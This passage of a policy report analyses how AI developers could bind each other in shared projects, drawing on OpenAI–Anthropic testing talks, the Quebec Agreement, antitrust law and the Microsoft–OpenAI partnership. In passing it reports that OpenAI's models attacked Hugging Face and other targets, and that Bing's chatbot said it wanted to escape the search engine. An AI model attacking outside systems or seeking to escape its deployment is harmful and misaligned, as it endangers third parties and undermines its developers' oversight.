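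Other explanations for the collapse are at least as good. The two countries wanted different aircraft, and a single measure of scope can't represent a dispute over whether a fighter should be able to land on a ship. German defence minister Boris Pistorius blamed the companies and said that the founders had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts. He also insisted that governments weren't responsible, though as a minister he had an interest in saying so. But the 2019 agreement had named a leader for each part, and the companies were still arguing about leadership seven years later.

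### The testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety work that depends on a rival's cooperation is vulnerable to the same kind of refusal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on 21 September 2026 that the two companies had negotiated over testing each other's models. They had done such testing once before, in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's public models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

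The new agreement would have been legally binding. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the South Korean broadcaster SBS's account of the original report, adds that the companies and their lawyers were working to finalise it earlier in 2026. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether they had finalised it before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other targets. Both companies declined to comment.

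Claims that the deal collapsed go further than the headline of the original report, which said only that the companies had "neared" one. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal reached the contract stage and that the companies then abandoned it "for unknown reasons". The deal may well have lapsed, but Ehsan's source is a podcast's summary of the reporting, which is weaker evidence than the original report.

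The planned deal between OpenAI and Anthropic was narrow in scope. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that each company would have had access to the other's commercially available models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to retain the other's data. The promise matters because retained data could be used for distillation, the copying of a model from its answers. Under these terms, a company that withdrew would have kept little except what it had learned about the other's weaknesses.

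If one company did pull out, several motives are plausible. Ehsan points to trade secrets and to the legal danger of releasing a model after a rival has warned about it in writing. He is reasoning about incentives and doesn't claim to know what happened. SBS mentions that Anthropic's Amodei had worried that cooperation between leading developers might break antitrust law. Customers filed an antitrust suit on 20 September over his call for the industry to slow down together, but that was months after the lawyers worked on the testing agreement.

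OpenAI, at least, had an alternative to Anthropic's testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that by November OpenAI had signed agreements with four independent evaluators. The evaluators would get much deeper access than Anthropic would have had, including source code, training data and some unreleased models. A company that can hire its own testers loses little if a rival stops testing its models, so the rival can't get tougher tests by threatening to stop.

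## Making decisions about scope binding

If Alder and Birch agree in January to train until the end of June, either company can still slow down, leave or reopen the question in April. Bowen and colleagues treat the ability to prevent such changes as part of the partners' environment and do not explain where it comes from.

In the model, a binding decision withholds both partners' rewards until progress reaches the agreed scope. Suppose the partners in the worked case have bound themselves to 11.2, the scope with the highest total payoff. At 8.7, the low-cost partner would like to finish, but it can't collect its reward yet. Continuing to 11.2 is worth about 4.28 to it, so it keeps working without being ordered to.

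The partners' disagreement also helps keep the agreement in place. Their ideal scopes move apart as they work, but the agreed scope of 11.2 stays between them. Any change would therefore make one partner worse off, and that partner will refuse to renegotiate. If the partners can pay each other, however, they may find a change that suits both, because the scope with the highest total payoff also moves. If they can't, the main danger is that one partner breaks the agreement.

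### Six ways to bind a partner

| Means | What it binds | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Companies' money and property | Courts or arbitrators | Damages arrive years later, and no judge can make engineers work well |
| Treaty | Governments | Other members, mostly by retaliating | A member withdraws, or its parliament refuses the money |
| Staged funding | The next payment | The funder | The funder pays anyway to rescue what it has already spent |
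| Shared custody of weights or chips | The ability to run, copy or release the model | Encryption and physical locks | Somebody already has a copy, or one keyholder blocks everyone |
| Outside verification | Nothing by itself, but it exposes breaches | Whoever acts on the report | The developer controls the evidence |
| Penalty for leaving | Membership | Whoever holds the deposit or shares | A partner stays and does very little |

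Shared custody of the weights comes closest to commitment in the model. If no partner can use or copy them until the project reaches the agreed point, a partner gains nothing by declaring the work finished early. Forethought's proposal to split the encrypted weights among nine founders could serve this purpose. But training requires usable weights on some machine, and the partner that operates it may be able to copy them.

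Contracts and treaties bind more kinds of behaviour, but they usually work after the damage is done. A treaty may also let its parties withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets states leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Staged funding is a good way to prevent a project from growing beyond its agreed scope, but it can work against commitment, because each payment gives the funder another chance to change its mind. To make sure that the project reaches that scope, partners would do better to deposit the whole budget with a third party at the start.

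Most of these methods are better at stopping a project than at keeping partners engaged in it. Partners can lock up chips, money or weights to stop a project at a certain point, but it is much harder to make a reluctant partner work well until then. Commitment is therefore more practical for a partner that wants a ceiling on capability than for one that fears the others will lose interest.

A deadline helps whoever writes the proposals, even though it seems neutral. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, the proposer's power depends on a fixed last round, and unlimited chances to reconsider would weaken it considerably. A managing partner therefore has a reason to invent deadlines, and the other members should ask who chose the date.

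### Fixed limits and conditional ones

In the worked case, being unable to respond to bad news could easily outweigh the benefit of a binding scope. Binding the partners to a scope of 11.2, when the low-cost partner would otherwise stop at 8.7, raises their total payoff from about 2.75 to 2.83, a gain of 0.08. Their combined reward at 11.2, valued at the start of the project, is about 4.0 before effort costs. If there is a 2% chance that they learn partway through that going on to 11.2 would cause an accident and destroy the whole reward, a commitment that forces them to continue has an expected loss of about 0.08 (2% of 4.0), which cancels the gain. This calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that the partners work as hard as before and ignores harm to anyone else.

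A *conditional limit* would bind the partners to 11.2 unless a test shows a specified danger. It keeps most of the benefit of commitment. In this example, the test can be set to trigger easily, because a false alarm that ends the project at 8.7 reduces the partners' total payoff by about 3%, while they lose everything if the test misses a danger. False alarms would do more harm to a project racing an outside rival.

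Neither partner should run the test alone, because from 8.7 onwards the low-cost partner would welcome a reason to stop and the high-cost partner would welcome a reason to continue. They also have to agree in advance whether an unclear result stops training, since the default favours one of them, as it does under unanimity.

The hardest part is choosing what to measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model passed a capability threshold. For the first threshold, these would centre on whether people could still monitor the model. Developers could adjust the limits as confidence in safety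 methods grew.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing the score meant to trigger the safeguards. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

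A shared project would avoid part of this problem, because all the partners could run the same code on the same model. They could also use a cruder fixed limit, such as a maximum amount of training compute. That would be easier to check and harder to argue about, but it would become less meaningful as training methods improved. A sensible contract might combine a fixed ceiling that only a unanimous vote can raise with a test that can stop training before it reaches that ceiling.

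### Payments, stakes and threats

Partners can also reduce their need to bind each other by changing what each of them wants. Bowen and colleagues examine two ways to do this with money. They also examine full cooperation, which the partners sustain by threatening to return to low effort. The following table gives figures for all three, calculated from their equations for the worked case.

| Change | Increase in total payoff |
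|---|---|
| Fixing the scope at 11.2 when it would otherwise be 8.7 | About 3% |
| Paying a low-cost decider to move from 10.1 to 11.2 | About 0.5% |
| Changing the stakes from 50:50 to about 63:37 | About 3% |
| Full effort from both partners, sustained by a threat | About 27% |

The *side payments* that would move a sole decider to a scope of 11.2 are small. If the low-cost partner decides and can commit, the high-cost partner, whose total payoff is about 1.6, would pay at most about 0.02 to raise the scope from 10.1. The low-cost partner would need only about 0.006 to agree. If the high-cost partner decides, the low-cost partner would pay up to about 0.012 to lower the scope from 12.0.

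The amounts grow later in the project. When progress reaches 8.7 and the low-cost partner wants to finish, the high-cost partner would pay up to about 0.24 to continue to 11.2, and the low-cost partner would need only about 0.07 to agree. Bowen and colleagues suggest that without commitment, the high-cost partner might offer a steady stream of payments to keep the project going, while the low-cost partner might offer a lump sum to end it. They found that version of the model intractable. Monthly payments would at least limit how much either partner could lose if the other broke the deal.

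In an AI project, the payment could be computing time or a licence to use the model. But a payment in return for a promise about future scope works only if the recipient will keep the promise, so commitment is still needed. In larger groups, payments also change who has power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* finds that where no member has a veto, being able to make payments helps a proposer get exactly what she wants, even though she ends up paying nothing.

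The partners can also trade stakes at the start. Bowen and colleagues simulate this for stakes that add up to one, like shares in a company. In every case they simulate, the best division gives the more productive partner a majority, and that partner's share grows with its productivity advantage. This is because a larger share increases effort more for a partner that finds the work easier.

The trade has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. In the worked case, moving to 63:37 makes the partners disagree more about scope, because the low-cost partner's ratio of cost to stake falls even further. Their stopping points move from 8.7 and 16.2 to about 8.6 and 22.0. A consortium that gives most of the revenue to its leading developer may therefore get better effort but more disagreement about when to stop.

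The threat to return to low effort is worth far more than the rest. With it, both partners in the worked case would start with nearly twice as much effort as before and finish in a little over half the time. Without commitment, the project would end at a scope of about 11.0 whoever decides, because the low-cost partner would stop cooperating at that point. If the partners could also commit, the decision rule would matter more than ever, because a low-cost decider would choose a scope of about 10.6 and a high-cost decider about 20.1.

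The paper's claim of a single outcome is a little too strong. In the worked case, the high-cost partner would agree to finish at 11.0 only if it expected no more help. If it expected even the selfish level of help, it would rather continue until 16.2.

The threat works only if partners notice quickly when one of them slacks off, so outside verification may be more useful for checking effort than for enforcing a scope. A monthly audit of chips and staff could make cooperation possible where trust is low. Cooperating partners would also build the model much faster, which a cautious partner might not want.

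### Britain's consent to the use of the atomic bomb

The United States and Britain made a binding promise about the atomic bomb that lasted less than five years. Roosevelt and Churchill's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) pooled the two countries' work on the bomb, which they called Tube Alloys. Its stated reasons were speed and avoiding the waste of building large plants twice. The Americans would bear far more of the cost.

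Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. They also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. The agreement had no end date, no procedure for leaving and no outside judge. In September 1944, they added that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this second document, so the secretary of war had to ask the British for one.

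*Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that on 4 July 1945, a month before Hiroshima, Field Marshal Wilson told the committee that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The Americans had followed the consent procedure, but because Britain agreed, we don't know what would have happened if it had refused.

Cooperation soon broke down. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes how President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When Britain then asked for help building its own plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also restricted what officials could share.

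By 1947 the United States wanted uranium from Britain and an end to Britain's right to block the use of American bombs. The United States was short of uranium, while Britain had a stock of about 3,200 tons. Members of Congress had been disturbed to learn that a foreign government could block the use of American bombs. In a note attached to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950), Arneson wrote that ending this right was a "salient objective" of the negotiations.

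The Americans got both. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the British delegates had arrived with instructions not to ship any of their uranium. They agreed to give up most of it, and the United States would receive all the uranium the Belgian Congo produced for the next two years. In January 1948 the three governments recorded the new terms in the minutes of a committee meeting, which American lawyers considered informal enough to avoid a Senate vote. Britain kept some exchange of information in nine agreed areas, but Lovett thought even this favoured the United States.

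Lovett was reporting success to the people who had demanded it, and the surviving copy of his statement is marked as a draft, but the order of events is clear. The promise had some force, since the Americans did not ignore it, and Britain could have asked for something in return for releasing them from it. But Britain had finished contributing to the wartime project and now needed American information more than the Americans needed British scientists.

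In December 1950 Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. According to Jessup, Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word made it no better if the word was no good. American officials later had the remark deleted from the minutes the two governments exchanged.

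Britain's right concerned use, so it is more like a partner's veto over releasing an AI model than a decision about scope. Such a veto is strongest while the other partners still need the one that holds it. It could last longer if that partner also had physical custody of something needed for use. When Britain hosted American Thor missiles from 1959, a British and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch one. A partner that holds part of a model's encryption key has a similar advantage, though it could still bargain its part away.

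### OpenAI's promise to assist another project

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI had ever acted on this promise, a race would have become a shared project, and the leading developer would probably have decided its scope.

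OpenAI has moved away from the promise without formally repealing it. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but the new principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published that April leave the promise out. Euronews (2026) interpreted this as the end of the commitment to step aside. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes a weaker replacement, in which Altman accepts that OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. In another of the principles, OpenAI reserves the right to change course.

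OpenAI's original promise to assist a rival was always a weak commitment. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the rival was close, safe and well intentioned, and the promise left the details to "case-by-case agreements". When the leading developers are only a few months apart, each can believe that the others should assist it. Unlike the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the promise had no other company as a party, so nobody could have sued to enforce it.

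OpenAI's 2018 promise did have one good feature. It depended on another project's progress and conduct, and applied only when OpenAI trusted the project in the lead. A company that promises to stop at a fixed date or capability may hand the lead to someone more reckless.

### Safety conditions that developers can rewrite

Developers' safety frameworks, such as responsible scaling policies, are conditional limits that each company sets for itself and can later change. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk and stopped testing for it before release. The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception is sensible for a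 company that fears losing the lead to a careless rival, but if every developer adopts it, one careless release could loosen the limits for all of them.

By September 2026, OpenAI wanted to apply conditions earlier. Altman argued that the older frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to developing them, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had begun to write a *safety case*, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before each large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expected to increase a model's capabilities significantly. In a shared project, requiring a safety case before such runs would protect a partner that fears accidents during training, which a condition on release cannot do.

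Some newer conditions are much vaguer. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human direction, "unless and until it can be done safely". Everyone can accept a condition like that because it postpones the argument about what counts as safe.

The revisions of 2025 and 2026 show that a framework describes what a company intends now. They don't show that developers always abandon their promises, because they strengthened some limits and weakened others. To rely on a framework for two years, a partner would need it in the contract, with a rule that both parties must approve any change.

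OpenAI complained that it had to accept a competitive disadvantage when it paused training, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Agreements between developers could solve this problem, if the law allows them.

### What competition law allows

The main obstacle in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause a hard case. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could describe such a pause as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

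Partners in a real joint project face less antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits and harms of joint research ventures, and ventures that notify the authorities face lower damages if they lose a case. The US Supreme Court decided in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006) that a lawful joint venture doesn't commit price fixing merely by setting the price of its own products. By the same reasoning, partners who have pooled their work should be fairly safe in deciding how capable their joint model will be.

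A promise by the partners to hold back their *separate* models is riskier, but a shared project may need one. Without it, a partner that loses the argument about scope can build the more capable system on its own. Holland & Knight considers the existing protection for joint research only partial and recommends involving the government.

Companies also have less official guidance than before. The US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that they did not ask for views on new ones until February 2026. Companies are cautious even about much smaller steps. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other about rivals copying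 their models.

In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that, in his personal opinion, people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.

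The two sides were partly talking about different agreements. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes several current and former officials who think existing law already permits genuine safety cooperation. Their template is a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. But that statement covers technical threats, and it doesn't settle the questions that scope involves, such as whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing.

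European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that promote technical progress, share the benefits with consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects. If the partners are competitors, their combined market share must not exceed 25%, which could exclude a project among the leading AI developers. Partners may agree not to do competing research during the project, but they lose the exemption if the ban outlasts it. A permanent ceiling on each partner's own models would therefore need a separate justification.

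The European Commission takes agreements on technical limits seriously. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to clean it further. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers limited a technology that reduced harm, whereas AI developers that agreed to slow down would be limiting capability to gain safety. The developers could make that argument under the exemption, but they would have to show that a less restrictive agreement, such as common safety tests, would not be enough.

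## Microsoft and OpenAI: rules rewritten during a shared project, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019 and have rewritten their agreement several times since. The revision of 27 April 2026 was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Their partnership is the best-documented case of two frontier developers sharing decisions, although the full contracts remain secret.

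Unlike Alder and Birch, Microsoft and OpenAI do different jobs. OpenAI trains the models, while Microsoft has supplied money and computing power and builds the models into its own products. Most of their known disputes have been about who may use a model and when, rather than how long to keep training it.

### What each company put in

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and committed another $10 billion in 2023. Much of the second sum was cloud computing instead of cash (Fortune, 2024). In return, Microsoft got the right to reuse OpenAI's models and a minority stake in its for-profit arm, which OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled. OpenAI got far more computing power than it could have bought on its own.

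Paying in computing time also suited Microsoft, because an hour of computing in its own data centres costs it less than it charges customers. In Bowen and colleagues' model, such an advantage could make Microsoft the low-cost partner for computing. OpenAI had a similar advantage in research, so it's hard to say which company was the low-cost partner overall.

The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft a say in whether OpenAI could merge with another project. Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the charter's promise to assist a safer rival project his top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation that drew on his notes. To join a larger shared project for the sake of safety, OpenAI would have needed the consent of an investor with a financial reason to refuse.

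By October 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion, roughly ten times that investment.

### The AGI clause

For most of the partnership, the contract gave the project something like an end point, because some of Microsoft's rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI. The companies changed both the test for AGI and the consequences of passing it.

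| Version | Who decided that OpenAI had reached AGI | What a declaration would end | Who gained from an early declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's rights to new technology | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | The board, subject to a profit test | The same | OpenAI, but the test made an early declaration difficult |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Microsoft's revenue share, some exclusive rights and its access to research methods | Mostly OpenAI |
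| April 2026 | Irrelevant to payments | No payments | Neither, as far as payments go |

Under the original rules, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, which the company defined publicly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before the declaration. An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable systems for itself, and Microsoft gained from every year the board waited.

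This was a sole decision, but finishing the project would have cut Microsoft off, whereas in Bowen and colleagues' model it rewards both partners. A partner in the model that receives nothing on completion does no work. Microsoft contributed billions anyway, presumably because it expected to earn a great deal from systems that fell short of AGI.

OpenAI also had a reason not to use its right too soon. It depended on Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft would have had little reason to expand them if it had no claim on future models.

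The reported 2023 version of the clause was less favourable to OpenAI than the public description suggested. The programmer Willison's history of the clause quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to that report, the 2023 agreement held that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so Microsoft was well protected against an early declaration of AGI.

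A profit test is an odd way to measure capability, because a weaker model with no competitors might pass easily when a very capable model, its price held down by cheap rivals, might never pass. The test also concerned the profits that a system *could* generate, so somebody would still have had to forecast them. This left room for the same argument about whether the work was done, even though the number looked objective.

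### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI, meanwhile, needed Microsoft's approval to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes that OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not completed the conversion by the end of the year. The deadline mainly threatened OpenAI, so Microsoft was in a strong position to ask for changes.

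Under the new terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. It also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

OpenAI announced that Microsoft, besides giving its consent, had given up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. OpenAI could also release the weights of some models and serve American national security customers through any cloud provider. Because so many terms changed at once, nobody can say what OpenAI received for giving up its sole right to declare AGI.

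The timing of a declaration still mattered a good deal. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, at a rate of 20% according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood adds that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first. Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models, could also end with AGI.

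Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI somewhat reduced its gain from a late declaration, because OpenAI was making these payments. If OpenAI paid Microsoft $100 and OpenAI's value fell by the same amount, Microsoft's shares would lose $27, so it would be only $73 better off.

One term gave Microsoft a reason to want an early declaration. Microsoft (2025) disclosed that if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably had little immediate effect. They are still a rare published example of one partner accepting a limit on its separate work.

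The panel made a false declaration much harder, but it couldn't make OpenAI declare AGI. OpenAI's freedom to delay probably mattered little, because a delay would have cost it money while the revenue share continued. More seriously, the companies did not say who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI they would use. A panel that interpreted AGI strictly could have extended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for years.

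### The removal of April 2026

After the October agreement, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing in those announcements changed the terms of their relationship. The two companies had changed those terms by the end of April.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total was now capped at an amount the companies did not disclose. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

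This ended the AGI clause's effect on payments. The timing of a declaration could no longer change either company's revenue share, so they no longer needed to agree on what AGI was. Microsoft exchanged a claim that could have ended at any time, or grown very large, for a limited one it could rely on until 2030.

The announcement does not mention the panel, Microsoft's access to research methods or the limits on its computing power. A declaration of AGI may therefore still have some effect under the contract. Reports of another revision in July 2026 remain unconfirmed. The April terms are the latest the companies are known to have published.

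Dates are much easier to verify than AGI, but they can create an incentive to delay. If OpenAI has a very valuable model nearly ready in late 2032, it could gain by waiting to finish it until 2033, when Microsoft's licence will have expired. Competition from other developers would discourage a long delay, but a short one might still be worthwhile, and Microsoft would find it hard to prove that the delay was deliberate.

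### The Deployment Safety Board

The AGI clause dealt with money and access. For safety, the companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they established in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a policy document for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

The companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a Microsoft product. The companies' teams prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Where appropriate, this work included adversarial testing and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft said it then ran a separate safety review of the model as part of a finished product.

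Neither company has published the board's consent rule, so outsiders can't tell whether both companies had to approve a release, what happened if their representatives disagreed, or whether releasing without approval carried any penalty. If both had to agree, the board applied the rule of "no release without consent", but if it only gave advice, a cautious partner had much less protection.

One report suggests that the joint board could consider parts of a system separately and withhold approval from some of them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a dispute from the winter of 2022. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

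The published triggers concern release and deployment, so the board offered little protection against an accident during training. The board also depended on both companies to bring it their models.

### The test in India

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before OpenAI released the model publicly in March 2023. Their reporting draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft bypassed the joint board and ran the test against OpenAI's advice, and the users did not know which model they were using.

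Madhyamam reports that Microsoft first denied the story and later confirmed it. The confirmation is the best evidence that the test took place, because Microsoft had nothing to gain by admitting it. Hagey's book also describes a test in India without the joint board's approval, but that account is weaker support than it seems, because both investigations relied on insiders and may have used some of the same ones.

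Earlier evidence was ambiguous. Fortune (2023) described users in India who had encountered a disturbing chatbot months before Bing's became notorious, including one who complained on 23 November 2022 about "Sydney", Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. But Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. The complaint could therefore have been about an older system rather than GPT-4.

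It is well established, then, that Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved it. Other parts of the story are less certain:

- **OpenAI's advice.** The claim that OpenAI opposed the test comes from The New Yorker's investigation. Microsoft's confirmation of the test does not necessarily extend to it.
- **Refusal or omission.** The published accounts describe a test without approval. They do not show that the board considered the test and refused it.
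- **What OpenAI's directors knew.** Hagey's account is that Altman failed to tell them about the test. Whether he meant to hide it is a separate question, and the account doesn't settle it.
- **Whether the test broke a rule.** Under the policy that Microsoft published in October 2023, a deployment in Bing would have needed a review if the model had reached a threshold. The rules in force a year earlier may have been looser.

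Microsoft's wider release of its chatbot in early 2023 followed a similar pattern. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft launched it anyway, and the chatbot soon told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. This launch is not evidence of a second breach, because a partner's warning is weaker than a joint board's refusal.

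### The 2026 trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Witnesses testified under oath about OpenAI's safety practices and its deals with Microsoft, but the testimony reported from the eighth day adds little about India.

Piedmont Exedra's account of that day covers three witnesses and does not mention the Indian test. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. It had also dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI. Natasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Her testimony makes Hagey's account more believable, but she was not a neutral witness because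 she had voted to fire Altman.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. He put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who replied that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer's answer is not evidence that Molo's claims were true, because Molo had asked him to assume them.

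Schizer's testimony on the Microsoft deals bears more directly on the AGI clause. He testified that in both 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. The 2025 deal, he said, expanded Microsoft's claim to future revenue if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, challenged his expertise, saying he knew nothing about AI technology and couldn't value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about AI to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Jackson also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had done its job. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but his basic criticism is reasonable. The right to end a partner's access to AGI could have been extremely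 valuable, and the public has seen no estimate of its value.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk announced he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether either company followed the joint board's rules.

### Where control followed contribution

Bowen and colleagues' model predicts that a partner can lose effective control if it depends on another's work. The clearest support comes from the change in Microsoft's exclusive rights, as its influence shrank when OpenAI became less dependent on it. When OpenAI had few other sources of computing power, Microsoft could insist on being its only cloud provider. The companies dropped that requirement in January 2025. By the time they signed the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses (Foley 2026,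 *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

OpenAI didn't use the original AGI clause, which also fits the model, since OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power. But a simpler explanation is that OpenAI didn't think it had built AGI.

The events of November 2023 show that the board's sole right to declare AGI might have been weak in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had the authority to fire Altman and did so, but they failed to persuade the company's executives and employees, and he was back within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him. If the board had tried to end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring AGI against the wishes of the staff, it would probably have faced the same resistance.

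Each partner's contribution explains the Indian test less well. OpenAI had done most of the work on GPT-4 but could not stop Microsoft from testing it. Microsoft had a usable copy and owned the search engine, so it could deploy the model without further help. A threat to stop work has little effect on a release once the other partner has a finished system.

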